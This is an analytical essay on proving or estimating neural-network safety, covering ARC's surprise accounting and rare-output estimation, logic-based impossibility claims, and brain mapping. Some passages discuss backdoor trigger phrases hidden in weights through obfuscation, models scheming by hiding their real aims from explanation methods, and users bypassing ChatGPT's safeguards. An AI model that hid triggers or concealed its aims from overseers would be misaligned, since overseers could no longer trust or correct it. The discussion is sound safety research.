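### Surprise accounting

People can judge a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds two amounts of surprise. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that had to turn out a certain way for it to work. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once one knows the explanation. An event of probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits.

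ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. Including the one bit for the explanation, the total is about 107 bits.

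The bottom half of the circuit mirrors the top half. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, and noticing that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other adds 7 more. Together these facts mean that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so the final OR must output "true". The total is now 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits, with no surprise left over. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but for many circuits it would not be.

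The figures depend on which possibilities one considers beforehand. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*, a reader questioned the figure of one bit for the OR gate. The person who replied agreed that this figure rests on a somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only AND and OR gates, and that this is an obstacle to making the method formal.

By ARC's standard, people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training it. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard this is. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Researchers put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but they failed. The networks in the compact-proof study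 are larger, but proving a lower bound on accuracy requires much less than full understanding.

### The probability of a very rare output

Sampling gives little information about failures much rarer than one in the number of runs, so an estimate that used a network's structure could be valuable even if it weren't a proof. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating the probability that an output passes a formal test, given a distribution of inputs.

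ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case where knowing a network's structure helps estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

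The estimate depends completely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a phrase appears in one prompt in a billion and makes all three conditions hold. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including the phrase, so the researchers would probably notice nothing. A user who knows the phrase could also cause the catastrophe every time they enter it.

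For language models, the 2024 work considered a modest version of the problem, estimating the probability that a model's next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular one. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling but not importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for that bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and breaks each one into a chain of more likely steps. If one input in ten reaches the first score level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine levels, the final probability is 10⁻⁹, but no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

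The ARC team turned to simpler networks, with random weights and no training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. (An MLP is a plain layered network without attention.) They start with a formula for the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. This is easy for one neuron. If *z* follows the standard bell curve, the average of relu(*z*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while the average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For whole layers, the method tracks the averages, the correlations between neurons, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

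On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling, and the advantage was larger for some rare events. Using about as much computation as running the network 5,700 times, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random samples would have about a 1% chance of including such an event even once. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

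Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks against such estimates, so that they can make a dangerous output rarer without having seen it. The result is progress on estimation, but it applies to networks with random weights, which lack the structure that training creates. Estimating the behavior of trained networks, and of networks designed by an adversary, remains an open problem. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

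### Networks that hide their structure

A heuristic estimate can be wrong if it misses structure in the network, and somebody may have hidden that structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody hid the trigger phrase in a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would not reveal it.

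ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could work for a developer who controls the training, but it offers less to someone who downloads finished weights from a developer they don't trust. By contrast, a proof that no input in a region produces a certain output holds however the weights were produced, although scrambling might make such a proof impossible to find.

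Even an accurate record of training may miss scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that the explanation must reliably cover scheming, although scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance. A method that looks for the causes of good performance could therefore overlook it. ARC claimed in a 2026 reply to have much clearer answers than a year earlier, but not necessarily more comforting ones.

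In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks that every behaviour of a network very likely has an explanation, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. At present, nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve a given kind of mathematics problem, so researchers have to run it on such problems and count how many it solves.

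### Rewriting a network as code

The 2023 plan to rewrite learned algorithms as ordinary software would avoid having to prove anything about a network. Omohundro told the commenter that people could often distil an intelligent system's behaviour on a particular task into simple code.

The smallest network that ARC analysed in detail shows how this can work. It has ten parameters, reads two numbers *a* and *b*, and says which position holds the smaller one. Training left it with an error rate of about one in 13,000, because two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. Once the researchers understood the design, they built a corrected version by hand:

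- After reading *a*, it stores *p* = relu(*a*) and *q* = relu(−*a*), so *p* − *q* = *a*.
- After reading *b*, it replaces them with relu(*b* − *a*) and relu(*a* − *b*).
- It scores the first position by subtracting the second of these from the first, which gives *b* − *a*, and scores the second position *a* − *b*.

The whole network therefore amounts to one line of code: if *b* > *a*, answer "first", otherwise "second". In exact arithmetic, this is right for every pair of different numbers. The theorem applies to the replacement, not to the trained network, which still makes mistakes.

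Engineers can use estimates and tests to judge whether the code is good enough to be useful, and reserve proof for the properties that must never fail. This also helps against an adversary who has hidden a trigger in the original network. The trigger would matter only if the code reproduced it, and in that case an attempt to prove the code safe for every input would fail.

But the programs distilled so far are tiny. Michaud and colleagues, cited by Gross and colleagues, automatically turned very small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into programs. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC's researchers found that some of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it has more neurons than the original, and they could not match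 most of the original's neurons to it.

Any programmer could write code to find the second-largest number without studying a network. Distillation would be most useful for tasks nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a pedestrian or answering a legal question, but these tasks may have no short program. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

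Short code can also be hard to predict. One simple procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Nobody has proved that it always reaches 1. Omohundro mentioned a very simple function that experts believe nobody can reverse in practice. He answered that people don't need to verify every program, because they can choose to build only those designed from the start to have a proof.

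## Whether theorems of logic rule out general guarantees

Logicians proved in the 1930s that no method can answer certain questions about every program. Several recent papers infer that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI, but the theorems rule out much less than that. Omohundro's point that people can choose which programs to build is also the usual answer to this objection.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

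The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D, which reads the code of any program and follows two rules:

- If H answers that the program would stop when given its own code as input, D runs forever.
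- If H answers that the program would run forever, D stops.

When D receives its own code as input, it stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, which an author can always prove wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite.

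Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is never printing a certain secret key. Suppose a verifier could decide this for every program. To find out whether a program M stops on an input *i*, a programmer could write a new program that runs M on *i* without printing anything and then prints the key. The new program prints the key if and only if M stops on *i*, so the verifier could be used to solve the halting problem.

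These theorems rule out a single procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. They still allow procedures that sometimes return "don't know", procedures that handle only certain kinds of program, and proofs about particular programs.

Theorems of logic do limit proof systems. A computer can eventually find any violation of the rule about the key by running a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Suppose that some sound proof system contained a proof for every program that obeys the rule. The computer could then search for a proof and a violation at the same time, and it would always find one of them. That would settle the question for every program, which no computer can do. So in any sound proof system, some programs that obey the rule have no proof that they do. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. An engineer who has written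 one of these programs must change it, find stronger axioms or do without a guarantee.

### Proofs about particular programs

Suppose a hospital pump receives a list of 24 requested doses, in millilitres. It starts with a total of 0 and goes through the list once. If a dose is positive and would not raise the total above 50, the pump delivers it and adds it to the total. Otherwise, the pump skips it. One proof covers every possible list. The program must stop because its loop runs exactly 24 times, and the total can't exceed 50 because no step raises it above 50.

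We could prove the limit on the total even if nobody knew whether the program stops. Suppose the pump's program handled one request at each step of the halving-and-tripling procedure, starting from a number a nurse types in, and stopped only when the procedure reached 1. Nobody knows whether the program would stop for every starting number, but the total still couldn't exceed 50.

Even a program that can run every other program may have provable properties. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, infers from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI that can carry out every possible computation. But Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that works for all programs, and an AGI would be one program. For example, a program that runs any code it receives and deletes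 every 7 from the output before printing it will never print a 7, even though no procedure can predict everything it will print.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2*ᵐ* states. If it runs for more than 2*ᵐ* steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But 1,000 bits give about 10³⁰¹ states, so this test is rarely practical.

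Similarly, Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in theory somebody could check it on all 2*ᴸ* possible inputs of *L* bits. The obstacle to verifying a single network is therefore time, as the NP-completeness result suggests.

### What the impossibility papers assume

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes an early and very strong claim, that people could not prove an AI system safe even if they managed to build a safe one. It draws partly on the opinions of AI researchers, one of whom considers the question open for arbitrarily powerful AIs. More recent papers offer theorems. Of those discussed here, two appeared in peer-reviewed journals, the paper by Melo and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* and another in *PNAS Nexus*. The rest are preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review.

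Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls a system aligned if its behaviour over all possible inputs scores at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is a chosen tolerance. Agarwal claims that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. A complete verifier certifies every aligned system, and a fast one finishes in time that grows only polynomially with the system's size. Someone who wants a guarantee about one pump does not need completeness, because they can accept a verifier that fails to certify some other safe pump.

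Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have finite precision and a fixed limit on input length. Another argument, which doesn't use Rice's theorem, is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. In the example, each system reads a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is above the system's threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. If a verifier tries *x* = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 both output 1 on all nine tests, so a sound verifier can't certify either.

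The argument applies only to verifiers that check outputs without using the parameters. A verifier that reads the code can compare *θ* with 0.05. Interval arithmetic also uses the parameters, and it covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, in which interval arithmetic could prove the desired property on at most 49% of the region tested. This shows a weakness of interval arithmetic rather than a general barrier to verification. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check every piece almost instantly. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in part of the region.

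Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, treats safety as a property of a single recorded interaction. A record is safe if the output complies with a written policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

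Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough number *n*, no proof can show that a particular record both complies and has complexity greater than *n*. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could search all proofs until it found one like this, then print the record. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the record's complexity is at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof.

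Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record of high complexity does not follow from the argument, which shows only that no one can prove the complexity is high. For example, if the policy requires the output to begin with a 0, a verifier can check compliance by reading one digit, however complex the rest of the record is. If the conclusion were true, Hasan's own remedy of attaching a proof of compliance to each output would also fail, because some of those proofs would not exist.

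In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls a system perfectly safe if it causes no harm on any input. Yao claims that checking this is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in which a single counterexample can prove that the answer is no. The claim assumes an AI flexible enough to behave in any way on a large set of inputs and a verifier that must handle the worst case, but engineers can choose designs that avoid that case.

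Engineers might still be able to build a safe system even if, as another argument claims, safe systems have zero volume among all possible systems. Zero volume means that a system chosen at random has no chance of being safe, but engineers don't choose at random. For example, the networks in which one particular parameter is exactly 0 also have zero volume, and anyone can make one by setting that parameter to 0.

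Yao also argues that machine learning can't be made safe, because people use it only for tasks whose rules they can't fully write down, yet they would need those rules to produce good enough training examples. Here Yao confuses the rules for doing a task with the rules for doing it safely. A programmer can require a car to stay two metres away from every object without writing down how to recognise an object. When the paper appeared in June 2025, a machine check of its main theorems in Lean was still in progress.

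Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

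In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs stop. A program G gives its own code to A, then runs forever if A answers that G stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. If A is safe, it can't answer that G stops, because that answer would be false. So G does stop, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove it, even though A can't give that answer.

The same argument applies to people. Suppose Ada never says anything false, and somebody asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. Friends who know she never says anything false can correctly predict that she won't answer "no".

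This theorem shows a loss of ability, since A stays safe by answering "don't know". The loss may be tiny, because a system fails this definition of AGI if there is even one problem it can't solve, including one built from the system's own code. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities, but they say that looser definitions of safety, trust and AGI may be compatible.

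*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, goes further than the other articles. It claims that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI systems because their behaviour is undecidable, and suggests letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. But undecidability alone does not make misalignment inevitable. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, yet the hospital pump's program always does. Likewise, the lack of a general test for misalignment doesn't make any particular system misaligned.

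### Systems that rewrite themselves

An AI that changes its own code could lose a property proved about an earlier version. Gumbau Mezquita models this as a fixed update rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

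However, the theorem assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers can choose a rule that never does this. For example, they can require that a new version replaces the old one only if a proof checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe, by induction every later version is safe. The system must be unable to alter the checker, and it will have to forgo some improvements that are safe but lack a proof.

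### Designing systems to have proofs

Melo and colleagues agree with Omohundro that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. They propose starting with a finite list of parts that provably have the desired property, and a list of operations that preserve it. Engineers can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of which will have the property.

This works well for guaranteeing that programs always stop. If programs A and B always stop, so does a program that runs A and then B, and so does one that runs A ten times. A programming language that allows only such combinations guarantees that every program stops. But programmers can't write some useful programs in it, such as one that can run any program in the language.

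Safety can be lost when parts are combined. The controllers for a conveyor belt's left and right motors may each be safe alone, but together they can tear the belt. Engineers therefore have to prove that each way of combining parts preserves the property they want.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting AI to finite machines that always stop leaves a similar problem in place. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so there is no general method for certifying properties across all possible finite hardware. But a manufacturer needs a proof only about the hardware it sells. Some properties, such as the pump's limit, also have one simple proof that covers every machine that runs the program correctly.

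Engineers can design some trained networks in this way too. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Its raw output could be any number, but a final step can replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The output is then always a valid probability, whatever parameters the network learns, though it may be a bad estimate.

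Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. For *x* between −1 and 1, the formulas relu(*x* + 1) − 1 and 2relu(*x* + 1) − relu(*x* + 1) − 1 both equal *x*. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, −1 to 1, for the shorter formula, but gives −3 to 3 for the longer one. Penalising wide intervals during training tends to produce networks more like the shorter formula. Agarwal cites a 2018 example in which Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train provably robust networks. Even with such training, developers must still state which outputs are acceptable.

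Tegmark and Omohundro would rather replace the networks with ordinary software. They argue that networks learn better than other software because training can improve them through many small adjustments, but that they have no special advantage once training is over, so ordinary software could then do the same work just as efficiently. That may be true, but nobody has shown it for a large model.

### Whether every safe system has a proof

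Tegmark and Omohundro also use logic to support their own case, in the argument that a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate. Gödel's completeness theorem, on which they rely, guarantees a proof only for first-order statements that are true in every model of the axioms. (A first-order statement can refer to all objects of some kind but not to all sets of those objects, and a model is any structure that satisfies the axioms.)

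If a property can't be proved from a set of axioms, it is false in some model of those axioms, but that model may not be the system people care about. Suppose the axioms for a lock include the fact that the right key opens it, but not the fact that nothing else does. Nobody can then prove from these axioms that a hairpin won't open the lock, because they also fit a lock that a hairpin can open, even if no hairpin can open the real one.

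Adding axioms doesn't always close the gap. For example, a program could search through all proofs from a standard set of axioms for mathematics and print the secret key if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, as mathematicians believe, the program will never print the key. But Gödel also proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that this program is safe. By the completeness theorem, the axioms therefore have a model in which the program prints the key, but only after a "number" of steps larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. No attacker could make a real computer run for that many steps.

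Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on computers having only a finite number of states, which helps their argument. If the axioms fully describe a finite machine and everything an attacker can do to it, a list of all the states the machine can reach either contains a violation or proves that there is none. Their conclusion is then correct, and they don't need the completeness theorem to reach it.

However, the proof may be too long for anyone to write. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴. There is a finite proof either that White can force a win or that Black can always avoid losing, but nobody has found it. The lack of a known proof doesn't mean that a clever enough player will find a winning strategy for White. In the same way, a computer with no known proof of safety may have no flaw for an AI to exploit. A proof can also start from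 axioms that are false for the real machine, such as the axiom that a motor stops as soon as its command drops to 0.

In the comments under Dickson's critique, Omohundro acknowledged that proofs about complex systems can be large, and gave this as a reason to design systems for verification. This is a better reason than the completeness theorem, because people can rely only on proofs that someone can write down and check.

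## The human brain as a test case

Nobody designed the human brain to have a proof of safety. The reader who questioned Omohundro chose it as an example of a system that seems obviously beyond verification. Written out, the example is a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something unbelievable from it:

1. Suppose some method could prove that any capable neural system always behaves safely.
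2. A person's brain is a capable neural system.
3. The method could therefore prove that a person will always behave safely.
4. Nobody believes that anyone could prove this.
5. So no such method exists.

The argument works only against a method meant to cover *any* capable system. A verifier that handles the 300-neuron aircraft networks can't handle a brain, but that is no reason to doubt the aircraft proofs. The conclusion that no capable AI can be proven safe requires a further premise, that every capable AI will share whatever prevents such a proof for the brain. Tegmark and Omohundro reject that premise, since they want people to build only systems that come with proofs.

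Step 4 is true for two reasons. A proof that a human brain will always behave safely would be extremely hard to find, and the claim is probably false. Almost anyone would do something dangerous in some situation, for example under threat or after a trusted colleague mislabels a syringe. A sound method cannot certify a system as safe if it would behave dangerously in some situations, so failing to certify the brain would not be a defect in the method.

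Narrower claims about people can be true and well supported. No one can run 100 metres in five seconds, whatever they are thinking, because human muscles can't deliver enough power. As with the weight on the spring, we can establish this limit without a simulation. Claims about what a person will choose to do are much harder to support and would have to start from a description of the brain.

### What researchers can map

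The most detailed descriptions of brains are connectomes, which are maps of neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain took about 33 person-years of such corrections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) then mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and the journal *Cell* published this map in September 2026. Reports disagree on how many connections the map contains. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives about 125 million,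 and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said it was impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips, then cut roughly a cubic millimetre of its brain into 27,972 slices. Imaging took six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data. People have corrected the automated tracing for only some of the neurons.

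| Nervous system | Part mapped | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | All of it | 302 neurons | About 5,000 |
| Female fruit fly | Brain | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million |
| Male fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 neurons | 125 to 300 million |
| Mouse | About 1 mm³ of visual cortex | Over 200,000 cells | About 500 million |

The human sample H01 has about 1.4 petabytes of data. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* identifies it as a fragment of the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old patient with epilepsy. The whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026) describes mapping them all at this level of detail as still far out of reach.

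*On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates that a map of 500 cubic millimetres of brain tissue would fill an exabyte, which is 1,000 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so its map would fill about 2,400 exabytes. At the speed of the mouse project, imaging would take around 600,000 years. Better microscopes could shorten this a great deal, and the figures don't rule out such a map in principle.

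A harder problem for a safety proof is that the mapping procedure destroys the brain, so nobody can map a living person's brain this way and then use the map to predict what that person will do. A map of somebody else's brain would help only as far as the two brains are alike. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared two maps of fly brains and found that the strong connections were mostly the same, but the number of synapses per connection was "surprisingly variable" within and between animals. In a region that flies need for memory, one map had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other.

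### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect map of a brain's synapses would not determine what the brain does, because it would not show how strongly each synapse acts. Researchers who simulate the fly brain usually assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note that one inhibitory synapse, which makes the receiving neuron less likely to fire, can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

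Two neural circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. Suppose a neuron receives ten excitatory synapses from one cell and three inhibitory synapses from another, and fires if the total excitation exceeds the total inhibition. If all the synapses are equally strong, the totals are 10 and 3 when both cells are active, and the neuron fires. If each inhibitory synapse is ten times as strong as each excitatory one, the totals are 10 and 30, and the neuron does not fire.

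The fly map also leaves out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one cell to another, and some weak connections. The fly's brain contains around 130 million chemical synapses, of which the map assigns 54.5 million to pairs of identified neurons. Still, simulations based on the map have predicted how some neurons respond to tastes, so the wiring clearly carries a lot of information. The map is good enough for making such predictions, but a proof would also have to account for everything it misses.

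Running a connectome as a program doesn't fill these gaps. Within days of the 2026 announcement, a developer connected a simulation of the male fly's neurons to the video game *DOOM*. IlSoftware.it points out that the developer chose which cells would move the player and fire the gun, and that the map alone doesn't reproduce the cells' electrical properties or the dynamics of the chemicals that carry signals between them. The gameplay therefore shows little about what a fly would do.

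Brains also change as they learn. Experience changes the strengths of the synapses according to some learning rule, so a proof based on their initial strengths covers only the brain at the start. A proof about a trainee nurse on her first day on the ward would not cover her a week later. A lasting proof would need an invariant, a property that the learning rule preserves whatever the person experiences, and nobody knows the full learning rule for any animal.

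Researchers can sometimes prove a property of a brain without knowing every number exactly. If they know that a connection's strength lies between two limits, they can try to prove the property for every value in between. A successful proof would apply to a whole family of possible brains, including the real one if the limits and the equations are right.

### The reflex of a worm

Researchers have tried formal verification on a small part of a real nervous system. A moving *C. elegans* worm usually backs away when someone taps its dish. In one experiment, 98% of intact worms did so, while the rest sped up or did nothing. Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues analysed the circuit behind this reflex in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015). They believed theirs was the first formal verification of a biologically realistic model of a neural circuit in an animal. Earlier work on a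 sea slug's feeding circuit had reduced its neurons to units that either send a pulse or don't.

The model, which biologists published in 1996, has nine neurons. The voltage *V* of each one obeys an equation of the form

*C* d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V*)/*R* + *I*(electrical) + *I*(chemical) + *I*(tap).

Here *C* is the cell's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage towards a resting level *V*₀, and *R* is the resistance to that leak. The remaining terms are the currents from electrical synapses, from chemical synapses and from the tap. An electrical synapse carries a current equal to its conductance times the voltage difference between the two cells. The current through a chemical synapse follows an S-shaped curve as the sending cell's voltage changes.

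A neuron called AVA drives the worm backwards, and one called AVB drives it forwards. In the model, the tendency to reverse is proportional to the difference between their voltages, added up over time. Islam and colleagues instead required AVA's voltage to stay above AVB's throughout a chosen interval after the tap, a stricter condition that is easier to check.

Their method combines simulation with a bound on how far neighbouring solutions can drift apart. For a single voltage that obeys d*V*/d*t* = −*V*, the distance between any two solutions shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. A simulation starting at *V* = 1 therefore stays within 0.1 of every solution that starts between 0.9 and 1.1. Widening the simulated curve by 0.1 on each side gives a tube that contains all of these solutions, so if the whole tube satisfies the condition, they all do. With d*V*/d*t* = *V*, the distance would grow from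 0.1 to about 15 after five units of time. When a tube is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the program divides the starting range and tries again, much as network verifiers split a region of inputs.

The researchers treated an uncertain conductance as an extra variable that never changes, so a tube could cover a range of conductances as well as voltages. They first varied one conductance between 10 and 1,000 in the model's scaled units. They proved that the worm reverses when the conductance is above about 47 and speeds up when it is below about 16, but they could prove nothing about the values in between. They concluded that no value makes an intact worm ignore the tap, although a value in that unproven range might.

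The proved region became much smaller when more conductances varied:

| Conductances that vary | Share of the range in which the worm provably reverses |
|---|---|
| One | 96% |
| Two | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.0001% |

The method could prove more than these shares show, and the researchers hoped to extend the ranges with more computing power. But the number of cases needed to cover a range finely grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. With 1,000 steps per conductance, one unknown needs 1,000 cases, two need a million and three need a billion, while a human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses.

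The analysis also produced a theorem about the model that does not hold for real worms. When biologists used a laser to destroy a pair of touch-sensing neurons called ALM, the worms tended to speed up after a tap, but the verified model predicts that they reverse. Ordinary simulations with the same equations also predict reversal, so the fault is in the equations rather than the proof.

These proofs are progress because they cover continuous ranges of strengths, which no number of simulations could exhaust. They are still very far from proving that a worm behaves safely. The model includes nine of the worm's 302 neurons and one kind of stimulus, and it predicts only the direction of movement for a short time. It also leaves out learning, although worms learn to ignore repeated taps. A proof that a person behaves safely would have to cover everything the person might do, not just a reflex,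 and someone would have to specify which of those actions are safe.

### How an artificial network differs

Unlike biologists, an AI's developers can read every parameter exactly, without damaging the network, so a proof can start from the same numbers that the computer uses. Anything they prove about those parameters also applies to every copy of the network that runs in the same way, whereas a proof about one worm's synapses might not hold for another worm.

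Developers can restart a network from the same state as often as they like. They can test whether the wording of a question affects the answer by asking a thousand fresh copies, each with a different wording. A person who hears a thousand versions remembers the earlier ones and begins to wonder what the test is for. An ordinary language model's parameters also stay fixed during use unless its developers train it further, though its behaviour may still depend on earlier parts of the conversation or on notes that the surrounding software has saved.

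The most important difference is that developers can redesign a network, but not a human brain, to make it easier to verify.

Researchers can read every parameter of a large neural network, but they still cannot reliably predict its behavior. ARC's researchers could read all 432 parameters of a small network and failed to understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

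If researchers could measure every synapse in a human brain, along with its chemistry and learning rules, and run the result as a program, they could copy, pause and restart it like any other software. But the program would have trillions of interacting parts, and they would still have no definition of safe behaviour to check it against. The reductio is therefore a fair warning about large networks trained in the usual way, even though they are much easier to measure than brains. It is a much weaker argument against systems whose designers gave up some ability to get a proof.

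Useful predictions about an AI system or a brain don't require a proof. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network trained on recordings from the mouse in the cubic-millimetre project. The network predicts how the animal's neurons respond to kinds of images that were not in its training data. Such a model supports claims about what usually happens but doesn't prove that it always will.

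### People as part of the environment

Human brains would matter to verification even if every AI were a short, readable program, because the effects of an AI's output often depend on what people do with it. A world model therefore has to include human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand. They write that such a model "itself would constitute an AGI system", which would then need its own safety proof.

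One proposal is to model people nondeterministically. The world model lists what each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all the listed actions. Designers can combine this loose description of people with precise models of sensors and motors.

Let *B* be the set of behaviours the model allows. An AI's policy is provably safe if the outcome is safe for every *b* in *B*. The guarantee holds if the person's real behaviour is in *B* and the rest of the model is right, without anyone having to predict which behaviour will occur. Enlarging *B* makes the guarantee more robust, but it may reduce the number of policies that pass and cannot increase it, because a policy that is safe for every behaviour in the larger set is also safe for every behaviour in the smaller one.

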